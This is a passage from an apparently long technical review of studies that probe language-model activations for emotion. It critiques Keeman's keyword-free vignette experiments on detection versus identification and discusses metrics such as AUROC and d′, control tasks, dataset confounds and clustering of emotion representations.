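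Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a harder check. They studied probes that identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the label for each word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

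A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

Each emotion vignette appears only once, so learning a random label for one text doesn't help the probe predict the labels of others. The control therefore needs to assign one label to each group of similar texts. For Keeman's vignettes, a researcher could assign a random emotion to each group of four vignettes that share an emotion and a topic. If a probe learned these labels almost as well as the real ones, much of its identification score could come from recognising types of scene. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for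 Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control for positions in a chain of reasoning and calculated selectivity from AUROC instead of accuracy.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) later questioned what a control score measures. It tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this was the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other experiments suggested that it was the most selective. The paper's explanation is that activations can contain the information needed for the control task, since a probe can find a word's random label if the activations identify the word. Similarly, a high control score on the vignettes would not prove that the probe was too powerful, because the activations might describe the scene well.

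### How the metric changes the gap

AUROC compares two groups, so eight emotions require an average of several AUROCs. One option is to average the eight one-versus-rest scores. Hand and Till (2001), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, proposed averaging over pairs of classes instead. Let *A(i|j)* be the probability that a random text with emotion *i* has a higher score for *i* than a random text with emotion *j*. For *K* emotions, their measure is

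$$M = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{A(i|j)+A(j|i)}{2}$$

Eight emotions form 28 pairs. *Learning with Multiclass AUC* (2021) proves that the two averages are equal when all classes are equally common, as Keeman's emotions are. Chance is 0.5 for both, because each averages comparisons between two groups. Keeman's figure shows chance for eight-class AUROC as 0.125, but that is the chance level for accuracy.

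Doubling an AUROC and subtracting 1 rescales it so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. Hand and Till note that the result is the Gini coefficient, another common measure of classifier performance. Rescaling lowers the identification score for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B from 0.933 to 0.866 and widens the gap from 6.7 points to 13.4. Keeman's erroneous chance level of 0.125 would make the rescaled gap look smaller, at only 7.7 points.

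Averaging over pairs can also mask very poor performance on particular pairs, as *A Multiclass ROC Curve* (2025) notes. If a probe could not distinguish rage from loathing at all but separated the other 27 pairs perfectly, the average would be 0.982. The instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B scored 0.981. Its gap of 1.9 points could therefore come from one pair that the probe completely confuses or from small errors across many pairs. Publishing all 28 scores would show which.

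AUROC also becomes less informative near its maximum. Signal-detection researchers often convert it to *d′*, the distance between the average scores of two groups measured in standard deviations:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

The conversion assumes that scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, and it gives only a rough summary when applied to an average of several AUROCs. Identification at 0.933 corresponds to a *d′* of about 2.1. Detection at 1.000 has no definite *d′*, because a perfect AUROC corresponds to an infinite distance. If 1.000 was rounded from a value as low as 0.9995, *d′* could be as low as about 4.7. The true distance could be somewhat smaller still, because a probe can rank a small sample perfectly by luck.

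In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) found the same problem in probes for demographic information. Their estimated distances ranged from about 8 to 40, yet the AUROCs were all close to 1. Keeman's detection scores likewise do not show how far apart the emotional and neutral texts are.

The gap in AUROC shrinks in larger models, but the gap in *d′* may not. The AUROC gap falls from 6.7 points in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to 1.1 in the base Gemma-2-9B, while *d′* for identification rises from 2.1 to 3.2. If *d′* for detection rose by more than *d′* for identification, the gap in *d′* would grow. The detection AUROCs are too close to 1 to determine whether it did.

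Accuracy can also be corrected for chance. With *K* equally common classes, the corrected score is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

Another option is to count the bits of information that a probe recovers about the label. Suppose the emotion label carries 3 bits. A probe that always gives the correct emotion a probability of one half leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it recovers 2. Dividing the bits recovered by the total bits in the label puts detection and identification on the same scale. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) used a related measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure also penalizes probes that need many examples to learn the task.

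The table applies these metrics to the artificial representation from the previous section, with a shared component of 4 and a category component of 2. The share of available bits counts only the information in the probe's final answers.

| Metric | Detection | Identification | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.935 | 6 points |
| AUROC, rescaled so that chance is 0 | 0.996 | 0.869 | 13 points |
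| Accuracy | 97.9% | 71.1% | 27 points |
| Accuracy, corrected for chance | 95.8% | 67.0% | 29 points |
| Share of available bits | 85% | 44% | 41 points |
| *d′* | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 standard deviations |

The gap in percentage points varies almost sevenfold across the rows, even though the representation is the same in each. Keeman reasonably chose AUROC over accuracy to avoid the artificial jumps that thresholds can create, but readers cannot tell from the size of an AUROC gap whether identification is slightly or much worse than detection.

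### One probe for both questions

A researcher can also train one nine-way probe on the eight emotions and neutral, then count its errors in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true label and a column for each predicted label. Emotional texts that the probe labels neutral are misses, and neutral texts that it labels with an emotion are false alarms. An emotional text that it labels with the wrong emotion is an identification error but not a detection error.

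Suppose the probe labels 6 of 96 emotional texts as neutral, gives 18 the wrong emotion and gets 72 right. It has detected emotion in 90 of the 96 texts (94%) and identified the correct emotion in 72 of those 90 (80%). Another probe might label 24 texts as neutral and identify the emotion in the other 72 correctly. Both probes have an accuracy of 75% on emotional texts, but the first probe's errors are mostly in identification, while the second's are all in detection. Zhang and Zhong's seven-way probes, which included neutral, could be analysed in the same way.

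The 80% figure leaves out the texts that the probe missed, which may also be the hardest to identify. It is therefore worth calculating a second identification score for all 96 texts, ignoring the neutral option and treating the highest-scoring of the eight emotions as the probe's answer.

The number of neutral texts also matters. In Keeman's set, half the texts are neutral, so a probe that always output "neutral" would be 50% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, which *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) defines as the share of correct answers in each class, averaged across the classes, would be 11%. Giving the neutral class less weight in training, or using fewer neutral texts, makes the probe less likely to output "neutral" by default.

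Merging the nine answers into "emotional" and "neutral" may give a different score from a two-way probe trained for detection. Iyer and colleagues found a similar difference in the models' written answers. Llama-3.1-8B had a macro F1 of 0.438 when they asked it to choose among 28 labels and then merged its answers into four types of sentiment, compared with 0.351 when they asked for the sentiment directly.

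### Uncertainty

Keeman's 95% confidence interval for identification in the base Llama-3-8B runs from 0.972 to 1.003, although AUROC cannot exceed 1. This can happen when an interval extends equally far on both sides of an average close to 1. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets also share three quarters of their texts. The five scores are therefore not independent, and the spread between them can underestimate the uncertainty.

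Hand and Till recommend bootstrapping for the multi-class AUROC. The researcher repeatedly draws a new sample from the test texts, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. The middle 95% of the results forms the 95% interval, which cannot go above 1. Related texts should stay together, as in Yen's study, which resampled the people described in the biographies instead of individual claims. To find the uncertainty of the gap, the researcher calculates both scores on each new sample and subtracts one from the other. However, if detection is perfect in the original sample, it will be perfect in every resample, so the bootstrap will wrongly show no uncertainty in the detection score.

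Scores for individual emotions are much less certain than the average. Hai and Li give the standard deviation of the AUROC for a probe that has learned nothing:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1n_2}}$$

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of test texts in the two groups. With 96 emotional and 96 neutral texts, this is 0.04. With 12 texts for one emotion and 84 for the others, it is 0.09, so a useless probe could score as high as 0.68 on a single emotion without this being unusual.

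### A recommended procedure

Keeman's larger set allows a fairer comparison than the original 96 vignettes. It has 24 vignettes for each emotion, four on each of six topics, and each vignette has its own neutral partner.

1. Hold out one topic at a time, including its neutral partners. This leaves 20 training texts and four test texts per emotion.
2. Use only the five training topics to choose one layer for both tasks and a regularization strength for each.
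3. Train eight probes to separate each emotion from its neutral partners, and 28 to separate each pair of emotions. The gap is the difference between the two average AUROCs. Publish the individual scores and the *d′* values too.
4. Train a nine-way probe with equal weight on each class, and report its confusion matrix.
5. Repeat the analysis with shuffled labels, and compare the detection probes with a word-list baseline.
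6. Calculate an interval for the gap by resampling groups of vignettes with the same emotion and topic, together with their neutral partners.

If detection is still perfect, the texts are too easy to show how large the gap is. The set also includes 48 vignettes with milder emotions, on which detection might be imperfect, but they would first need their own neutral counterparts.

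## The experiment with emotional vignettes that name no emotion

Keeman's experiment compared emotional texts that name their emotion with emotional texts that don't. On the second set, probes detected emotion almost perfectly, and their AUROC for identifying which emotion was present was only 1 to 7 points lower than on the first. They should have failed on the second set if activations reflected only emotion words. The drop in identification is harder to explain, because the two sets differ in much more than keywords.

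### The texts and the models

The keyword-rich set has 80 texts, ten for each of Plutchik's eight emotions, from the crowd-enVENT corpus of Troiano and colleagues. The keyword-free set has the 96 neutral texts and Keeman's 96 vignettes, twelve for each emotion, with four on each of three topics. Keeman's rules for the vignettes excluded emotion words, sentiment phrases and descriptions of a character's inner state, so only events and behaviour could convey the emotion. In one rage vignette, papers lie scattered across a conference table after a falsified report comes to light.

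Keeman ran both sets through Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B, from Meta, and Gemma-2-9B, from Google DeepMind. The last number in each name is the approximate number of parameters in billions. Keeman used a base version of each model, trained only to predict text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions. The experiment ran on a laptop, and Keeman released the texts and code, so it would be easy to repeat.

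### Detection and identification scores

The table shows each model's best residual-stream scores. The detection depth column gives the layer where the detection score was highest.

| Model | Detection, keyword-free | Detection depth | Identification, keyword-rich | Identification, keyword-free (95% interval) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 1.000 | layer 4 of 16 (25%) | 0.999 | 0.933 (0.904–0.963) | 6.7 |
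| Llama-3.2-1B base | 1.000 | layer 6 of 16 (38%) | 1.000 | 0.954 (0.941–0.967) | 4.6 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 1.000 | layer 3 of 32 (9%) | 1.000 | 0.981 (0.970–0.993) | 1.9 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 1.000 | layer 4 of 32 (13%) | 1.000 | 0.988 (0.972–1.003) | 1.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | 0.999 | layer 4 of 42 (10%) | 1.000 | 0.987 (0.975–0.998) | 1.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B base | 1.000 | layer 5 of 42 (12%) | 1.000 | 0.989 (0.981–0.997) | 1.1 |

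Identification was still very good without keywords. A grief vignette scored higher for grief than a vignette about another emotion roughly 93 times in 100 in the weakest model and about 99 in the strongest.

Keeman also trained identification probes on the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward sublayers, which makes 18 comparisons between the two sets of texts. In 12 of them, identification was significantly worse on the texts without keywords. Keeman calls the effects uniformly large, with values of Cohen's *d* from 1.21 to 8.42. Cohen's *d* divides a difference by the spread of the scores, and scores close to 1 have little spread, so even a drop of one or two points can give a large *d*.

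The last column shows the gap between detection and identification on the same vignettes. Keeman's figure labels this gap as the drop from removing keywords, but that drop is the difference between the two identification columns. The two values are nearly equal (6.7 and 6.6 points in the weakest model) because detection without keywords and identification with keywords both score about 1.

Keeman took the term "affect reception" from research on the brain. In the account Keeman cites, a fast pathway detects that something matters emotionally within about 12 milliseconds, and a slower one, at about 40 milliseconds, allows the brain to identify the emotion. Keeman presents this as an analogy and does not claim that transformers have similar pathways. The main parallel in the probing results is that detection reaches its maximum in early layers and identification peaks later.

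A single representation that grows stronger with depth would produce the same order. Suppose that, in the artificial representation described earlier, the shared component is always twice as strong as the category component. When their strengths are 2.3 and 1.15, detection has an AUROC of 0.951 and identification 0.808. Doubling both strengths raises detection to 1.000 and identification to 0.959, and identification reaches 1.000 only after both double again. Detection reaches 1.000 first because its signal is stronger, even though both signals grow at the same rate.

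### How the two sets differ

Keeman attributes the drop in identification to the missing keywords. But the sets also come from different writers and contain different kinds of text, and these differences could have contributed to the drop.

The 6,600 texts in crowd-enVENT average about 20 words and came from 2,379 people, who described events in their own lives. Keeman's vignettes are third-person scenes by one author and average 116 words. For these vignettes, a probe that reads the activations at the end of the prompt therefore depends on the model having combined information from a much longer passage.

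The keyword-rich set also has no control for topic. In crowd-enVENT, "spider" is among the most common nouns in the texts about fear, and "birthday" is among the most common in those about surprise. Troiano and colleagues tried to reduce such repetition by giving later writers a list of topics to avoid, such as death and illness for sadness. But some topics remained typical of one emotion, which could help a probe identify emotions in the keyword-rich set even without the emotion words. Keeman spread each emotion over three topics, so topic is less useful for identifying the emotion in the vignettes.

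Crowd-enVENT is also an odd source for a keyword-rich set, because its design discouraged writers from naming emotions. Each writer completed a sentence such as "I felt anger when/because...", which already named the emotion, so they had less need to repeat it. Keeman says that the 80 selected texts contain explicit emotion words, but doesn't say whether these come from the opening phrase or from what the writers added. If Keeman kept the opening phrase, many texts would contain their own label, and a near-perfect identification score would be unsurprising.

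Crowd-enVENT covers twelve emotions, including trust but not anticipation. Keeman reports ten texts for each of Plutchik's eight emotions but doesn't explain where the ten for anticipation came from.

The corpus could support a much cleaner test. Before showing 1,200 of the texts to readers, Troiano and colleagues replaced the name of the emotion, related forms and synonyms with three dots, masking "furious" in a text about anger, for example. A researcher could run the original and masked versions of each text through a model and compare the identification scores, with the author, topic and remaining words unchanged. A researcher could also add a sentence such as "He was furious" to Keeman's vignettes and measure how much identification improves.

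### The missing detection score

Keeman concludes that removing keywords impairs identification and leaves detection untouched. This requires four scores, but the paper reports only three.

| | Keyword-rich texts | Keyword-free texts |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | not reported | 0.999–1.000 |
| Identification | 0.999–1.000 | 0.933–0.989 |

Scoring detection requires neutral texts, and Keeman lists none for the keyword-rich set. The paper still states that detection and identification are both highest when keywords are present.

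Whatever the missing score was, removing keywords cannot have lowered the AUROC for detection by more than about 0.001, because the keyword-free score is already that close to the maximum of 1. Removing them could still have moved emotional and neutral texts closer together, because AUROC hardly changes near its maximum. A useful comparison would need harder texts, for which detection is good but not perfect.

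Crowd-enVENT has 550 texts by people who were asked to describe an event that caused them no particular emotion. Troiano and colleagues note that many of these texts describe dramatic events that left the writer unmoved. That makes them poor examples of neutral text in the ordinary sense, but useful for testing whether a probe detects emotion or merely important events.

### Training on one set and testing on the other

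Keeman also trained eight-way probes on one set and tested them on the other. This test is demanding because the sets differ in so many ways. The table gives each AUROC and, in parentheses, how many points lower it is than the AUROC of a probe trained and cross-validated on the same kind of text as the test set.

| Model | Trained on keyword-rich, tested on keyword-free | Trained on keyword-free, tested on keyword-rich |
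|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 0.809 (12.4) | 0.924 (7.5) |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 0.852 (10.2) | 0.961 (3.9) |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 0.925 (5.6) | 0.950 (5.0) |
| Llama-3-8B base | 0.927 (6.1) | 0.947 (5.3) |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | 0.921 (6.6) | 0.956 (4.4) |
| Gemma-2-9B base | 0.943 (4.6) | 0.958 (4.2) |

The probes trained on vignettes scored at least 0.924 on short first-person texts by other people. A probe that had learned only Keeman's style, or only the particular scenes in the vignettes, would do poorly on those texts, so the probes must rely largely on something the two sets share. That could be the emotion itself or vocabulary associated with each emotion, such as words about funerals in texts about grief.

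Probes trained on the vignettes transferred better than probes trained on keyword-rich texts in all six models. Keeman's explanation is that a probe learns a purer emotional signal from keyword-free texts, whereas one trained on keyword-rich texts learns to rely partly on words that the vignettes lack. But the keyword-rich texts are also an easier test set. The shortfalls in parentheses allow for this, and by that measure the two directions differ by only 0.4 to 2.2 points in the four larger models. They still differ by 4.9 and 6.3 points in the two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, so Keeman's explanation remains plausible there. The vignette set also has more training texts (96 against 80) and a better spread of topics, either of which could help a probe generalise.

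The paper reports slightly different transfer scores in different places. For training on keyword-rich texts and testing on vignettes, a later table lists scores of 0.904 for Llama-3-8B instruct and 0.917 for the base version, both lower than in the main results. These differences are too small to change the overall pattern.

Keeman measured transfer only for identification. The keyword-rich set contained no neutral texts, so it could not be used to test whether a detection probe trained on the vignettes also works on other people's writing. Near-perfect detection has therefore been shown only on one author's texts.

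### Model size and instruction tuning

The gap is 4.6 to 6.7 points in the smallest model and 1.1 to 1.9 points in the larger two. Keeman concludes that increasing a model's size makes its representation of emotion more abstract and less dependent on keywords.

The six models provide limited evidence for a trend with size. Almost all of the change occurs between one billion and eight billion parameters, and the eight- and nine-billion-parameter models are too similar in size to extend the trend. The two Llama models also come from different releases, so they may differ in training as well as size.

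The larger models may also do better partly because their activation vectors are longer, which gives the probe more features. Each vector has 2,048 numbers in Llama-3.2-1B, 4,096 in Llama-3-8B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B. Barenholtz had a similar problem when comparing language models with much shorter word vectors, so he reduced each representation to its 300 main directions of variation and trained a second set of probes. This made little difference to the language models' scores in his tests on places and historical figures. The same check on Keeman's activations would show whether the larger models do better because they represent emotions more clearly or partly because their vectors are longer.

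In all three models, the base version had a smaller gap than the instruct version, by 2.1, 0.7 and 0.2 points. Keeman suggests that identification without keywords is slightly easier before a model is tuned towards a particular style of response. But the confidence intervals for the base and instruct versions overlap in every model, and three unrelated differences would all favor the same version a quarter of the time by chance. The results better support Keeman's other conclusion about tuning, that base models already contain most of the information needed to identify the emotions.

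### Vivid scenes without emotion

Keeman used 24 vivid but unemotional scenes to test whether the detection probe had only learned to recognise vivid writing. The scenes average 105 words, about the same length as the vignettes, and have similar sensory detail and sentence structure. Keeman trained the probe on all 192 original texts and then applied it to the scenes. He ran this check on only one model, Llama-3.2-1B instruct.

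At layer 10, the probe gave the scenes an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, and the median was 0.005. The highest score was 0.34, for a description of a salt flat. Nature scenes averaged 0.11, compared with 0.003 for routine processes such as growing vines. The probe classified none of the 24 scenes as emotional, which makes vividness an unlikely explanation for its success at this layer. With so few scenes, though, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 12%.

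Keeman highlights that the emotional vignettes' average score, 0.999, is 25 times that of the vivid scenes. The comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on the vignettes but not on the scenes. Probes are often overconfident on their training texts, so the vignettes' average would probably be somewhat lower if the probe had not been trained on them.

The check is also less informative about early layers, which matter most for the claim that detection comes first. Detection reaches its maximum at layer 4 in this model. The average score of the vivid scenes was 0.32 at layer 0 and had fallen below 0.17 by layer 7. Keeman gives detailed results only for layer 10. The probe may therefore have relied more on vividness or vocabulary at layer 4 than at later layers.

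Keeman describes layer 0 as the token embeddings, the starting vectors before any attention, and attributes the higher scores there to vocabulary. This account cannot be quite right if the probe uses the activation at the prompt's final colon, as it does elsewhere in the study. The colon's starting vector is the same for every text, so the probe would give every scene the same score. Keeman reports different scores for different scenes, so either "layer 0" already includes some attention or the activations came from another position.

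The remaining possibility is that the probe responds to human stakes, which the vivid scenes lack. The dramatic "no emotion" texts in crowd-enVENT would help test this because their writers reported little emotion, with an average intensity of 2.1 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for sadness.

### Word cues that remain

Keeman used a program to search the original vignettes for emotion words, with a list of about 20 to 25 terms for each of six emotions, and for about 70 positive or negative words. There was no list for trust or anticipation. The program found no emotion words in the "overwhelming majority" of vignettes, but the paper gives no exact figure. Keeman concludes from this check that surface-level word cues cannot explain the probes' success.

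A short word list is too weak a test for that conclusion. Barenholtz found an example in research on whether language models represent pain. Reviewers of that research had tried to separate sentences about pain from control sentences by counting keywords, and reached an AUROC of at most 0.73. The models did much better, so the reviewers concluded that their performance was not due to vocabulary. Barenholtz then averaged static word vectors over the same sentences and reached 0.85 to 0.88. The language models still did better, at 0.91 to 1.00, but their advantage was about half as large as it had been over keyword counts.

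A trained baseline can also identify emotions surprisingly well. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compared probes on a language model's activations with a classifier that used only weighted word counts. With ten emotions and a chance level of 10%, the best probe was 63.6% accurate on held-out texts and the word-count classifier was 54.6% accurate. The classifier's improvement over chance was therefore more than four fifths of the probe's. As far as the comparison shows, these texts were not written to avoid emotional vocabulary, so the baseline might do much worse on Keeman's vignettes.

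Keeman reports no trained baseline using word counts or averaged word vectors. With only 12 vignettes per emotion, a word-count classifier would have little chance to learn which words matter. Averaged word vectors would be a fairer comparison because they include associations learned from a large body of other text. A researcher could keep Keeman's folds and probes and replace the activations with these averages. If detection stayed near 1.000 and identification fell far below 0.93, the vocabulary would account for detection but not for identification. If both fell substantially, the case that the activations carry emotional information beyond word associations would be stronger.

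### A larger set of texts

In April 2026, Keeman released *AIPsy-Affect*, which includes the original vignettes and neutral texts and expands the set to 480 items.

| Type of text | Number | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Intense emotional vignettes | 192 | eight emotions, six topics, four texts each |
| Matched neutral texts | 192 | one for each intense vignette |
| Moderate emotional vignettes | 48 | eight emotions, three topics, two texts each |
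| Vivid neutral scenes | 48 | no human stakes |

The six topics are financial betrayal, professional violations, medical or institutional failure, caring for someone, inheritance, and witnessing an event in public. Keeman intends each topic to work with any of the emotions. A financial betrayal can cause rage at the thief or terror about a child's future, for example, and positive emotions can follow if events turn out well. The earlier paper describes the topics differently, listing a death, a ruined career and the end of a relationship as the three topics for grief. Keeman doesn't explain how these correspond to the new categories.

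The matched pair about the college fund shows the design's strength and its limits. The people, objects and length barely change, but the father's actions do. In the emotional version, he has thrown the papers on the floor, and he picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. In the neutral version, he has sorted the papers, and he checks an account online and updates a spreadsheet.

The two versions also differ in sentence length. The emotional one has eight sentences, and the last three have five words each. The neutral one has six and ends with a long one. If the other pairs follow this pattern, a probe could use sentence length to separate emotional from neutral texts. Fiction often uses short sentences to convey emotion, so a model might well associate the two. Testing the probe on neutral texts written in the same clipped style would show how much this matters.

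Keeman tested the larger set more thoroughly for emotion words. The tests included the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which lists about 14,000 English words and the emotions associated with them. Emotion-associated words were slightly less common in the emotional vignettes (6.0%) than in the neutral texts (7.1%). The eight emotions differed from one another in only two of the lexicon's categories, and only weakly. VADER, the sentiment program, often misjudged whether a vignette was positive or negative. Its median score was negative for amazement and admiration, and slightly positive for rage and grief. Simple word lists therefore cannot identify the emotions in this set, though VADER scores partly separate emotional from neutral texts.

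Keeman names two further weaknesses. The loathing vignettes may contain indirect cues, such as dehumanising language that describes a child as a "scheduling problem". Vignettes about admiration or amazement may simply be more interesting than their neutral partners, so a probe could detect how interesting the text is instead of its emotion. The results for loathing, admiration and amazement therefore need separate checks.

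The moderate vignettes describe less serious versions of similar situations, such as irritation that builds over a working day. Keeman suggests using them to compare the two proposed mechanisms. Detection should weaken as the emotion becomes less intense, while identification should stay about the same. *AIPsy-Affect* does not test this prediction on any model's activations. Keeman alone judged how intense the texts are.

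### The outside classifier

The off-the-shelf classifier that Keeman ran on *AIPsy-Affect* is by Jochen Hartmann and labels text as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. It gave the moderate vignettes an average probability of 0.287 of being emotional, much closer to the 0.236 for the matched neutral texts than to the 0.439 for the intense vignettes. It identified the emotion in only 10 of the 192 intense vignettes, an accuracy of 5.2%, compared with 82.5% on keyword-rich texts.

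Keeman presents this as the same pattern the probes showed, with detection intact and identification impaired. But the classifier was not very good at detection either. Keeman's test statistic implies that an intense vignette had a higher emotional score than a random neutral text 73% of the time, an AUROC of 0.73. VADER, which uses a word list, reached 0.69 on the same texts. The probes scored close to 1.000 on the original set, so the classifier lost much of its ability to detect emotion and nearly all its ability to identify it.

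The score of 5.2% looks worse than guessing, which Keeman puts at one in seven, or 14.3%. The score could be this low because the classifier has no labels for trust and anticipation, and because it can answer "neutral".

The classifier's lack of labels for trust and anticipation explains little of its low score on the vignettes. Those two emotions account for 48 of the 192 vignettes. Even if all 48 counted as wrong, the classifier would have identified only 10 of the other 144, or 6.9%. Keeman must have accepted some substitute labels in the keyword-rich test. Twenty of its 80 emotional texts were about trust or anticipation, so without substitutes the score could not have exceeded 75%, but the reported score was 82.5%. *AIPsy-Affect* does not say which labels counted as correct, or whether the same rule applied to the vignettes.

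The neutral option explains much more. Suppose that the classifier gives some emotion label to a fraction *q* of the vignettes, and that its choice of label has nothing to do with the real emotion. If each label is correct for only one of the eight emotions, then each vignette that gets an emotion label has a one-in-eight chance of getting the right one:

$$\text{expected accuracy} = \frac{q}{8}$$

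Keeman doesn't report *q*, but the average emotional probability of 0.439 gives a rough estimate. With that value, the accuracy expected by chance is 5.5%, or between 10 and 11 correct vignettes. The classifier got 10 right, which is about chance level after accounting for its neutral answers.

This calculation doesn't depend on which emotion labels the classifier uses most. If it chose disgust, its most common label, whenever it didn't choose neutral, it would label some loathing vignettes correctly and every other vignette incorrectly, and would also score *q*/8.

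The result suggests that this classifier's labels contain little information about the emotions in the vignettes. To measure identification properly, Keeman could ignore the neutral option and calculate a one-versus-rest AUROC for each of the six emotions that have a label. A general bias toward disgust would not affect the AUROC, which depends only on whether the disgust score is higher for loathing vignettes than for the others. The classifier could have low accuracy and still rank the vignettes fairly well.

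The classifier may also have succeeded on the keyword-rich texts partly because of their style. According to Keeman, it was trained on Reddit comments, which are usually much closer to the short first-person texts in crowd-enVENT than to Keeman's long third-person vignettes. As in the probe comparison, the two sets of texts differ in style as well as in keywords.

### One author and no independent replication

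Keeman wrote all the vignettes and their neutral partners, and no independent readers rated them, although Keeman plans a version with several clinicians. *Whether, Not Which* argues that the texts can be trusted in the meantime partly because the models detected emotion in them almost perfectly. That part of the argument is circular, because the texts are supposed to test whether the models can detect emotion.

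Human ratings would also provide a benchmark for the identification AUROC of 0.989, since nobody knows how often readers would choose the intended emotion. If readers often confused amazement with ecstasy, for example, a probe that made the same mistakes would be limited by the texts, not the model.

Collecting such ratings would not be expensive. Troiano and colleagues had five people read each of 1,200 texts, and paid each person £1 to read five texts and answer questions about them. At that rate, five readings of each of the 192 intense vignettes would cost £192 before fees. Even if the rate were five times higher to allow for the vignettes' length, the total would be under £1,000.

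The lack of other authors also limits what the results imply for practical uses. Keeman suggests that even a small model could detect distress in messages to a crisis service when the writer avoids emotion words. People in distress would usually write in the first person, and *AIPsy-Affect* warns that first-person texts might give different results. The detection probes would need testing on real messages, including ordinary messages about serious subjects.

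No independent replication of Keeman's vignette experiment appears to have been published by December 2026. In May 2026, Keido Labs, where Keeman works, listed two follow-up projects of its own. One concerns the directions in the residual stream that detection and identification use, and the other is a version of Gemma with its supposed emotion-detection circuits suppressed. The only discussion on Keeman's public page for the larger dataset at that time was an automated message about its file format.

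## How emotional activations are arranged

Keeman's probes detected a consistent difference between emotional and neutral texts. That difference could be emotion in general, or something that often comes with it, such as high stakes for the people involved. Psychologists also describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) and arousal (how activated or calm a person feels). Several studies have mapped how models arrange emotions internally, but many of their methods remove the difference between emotional and neutral text before analysis.

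### Two clusters and 28 labels

In November 2026, Iyer and colleagues looked for the distinctions that stand out in activations when an algorithm groups them without labels. They prompted seven models to identify the emotion in each of 36,308 comments from GoEmotions, the Reddit dataset described earlier. They then ran k-means on the activations at the end of the prompt. This algorithm divides texts into a chosen number of groups, keeping each text as close as possible to the centre of its group.

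They tried every number of groups from 2 to 35 and measured how well separated the groups were with the silhouette score. If a text's average distance to its own group is *p*, and its average distance to the nearest other group is *q*, its silhouette is

$$\frac{q-p}{\max(p,q)}$$

The score is near 1 for a text well inside its group and near 0 for a text on a border. In all seven models, the average score was highest with two groups, which largely separated positive from negative comments. Labeling one group positive and the other negative gave a balanced accuracy of 78% to 84%.

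Neutral comments did not fit either side of this split. They made up 35% of the dataset, so separating neutral from emotional comments would also have produced two large groups, but k-means divided the comments by valence. Valence therefore seems to account for more of the variation in these activations than whether a comment is emotional. The result doesn't show whether neutral comments lie between the positive and negative ones or off to one side of both. A linear detection probe would work well only in the second case.

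Finer distinctions formed much weaker groups. With 28 groups, two comments with the same label landed in the same group only 14% to 18% of the time. For different emotions from the same family, such as fear and nervousness, the figure was 5% to 6%, and for emotions from different families it was about 3%. Yet the earlier linear probes recovered much of the label information from the same activations.

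Emotions can form weak clusters and still be detected by probes, because k-means groups texts by their largest differences, while a probe can use a small one. Suppose positive texts lie around +10 in one direction and negative texts around −10. In a second direction, surprised texts lie around +2 and unsurprised ones around −2. The standard deviation around each of these values is 1. Splitting the texts by valence reduces their average squared distance from the group centre by about 100, while splitting them by surprise reduces it by about 4. With two groups, k-means therefore splits by valence and mixes surprised with unsurprised texts. A probe trained to recognise surprise can ignore the first direction and classify 97.7% of texts correctly.

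The real activations have many such smaller directions. The averages for the 28 labels spread over roughly 8 to 12 dimensions, so valence is only the largest of several distinctions. Human judgments of the same dataset also group into positive and negative emotions, so the coarse split, which Iyer and colleagues call "overcompression", need not be a failure of the models. Related emotions grouped together less consistently when they used a different clustering method.

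### How Anthropic builds emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues worked from labels. They built one vector for each of 171 emotion words in five steps:

1. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character experiences the emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics.
2. They ran each story through the model and averaged the residual stream over every token from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
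3. They averaged the results over all the stories for each emotion.
4. They subtracted the average over all the emotions.
5. They ran neutral texts through the model, found the main directions in which those activations varied, and removed these directions from the emotion vectors. They removed enough directions to account for half of the variance in the neutral activations.

The fourth step removes whatever the emotions have in common. Let *μ<sub>k</sub>* be the average activation for emotion *k*, *n* the average for neutral texts, and *μ̄* the average over all the emotions. Then

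$$\mu_k - n = (\bar{\mu} - n) + (\mu_k - \bar{\mu})$$

The first term on the right is the shared component, the step from neutral to the average emotion. The second is the category component. Subtracting *μ̄* leaves only the category component, so these vectors describe identification by construction. They would be the same even if the shared component were very strong or absent.

The vectors also add up to zero, so no text can score highly on all 171. The fifth step only removes directions along which neutral texts differ, so it doesn't restore the shared component. Khan and colleagues tried the same kind of cleaning on their own emotion directions and warn that it may also discard information about sentiment.

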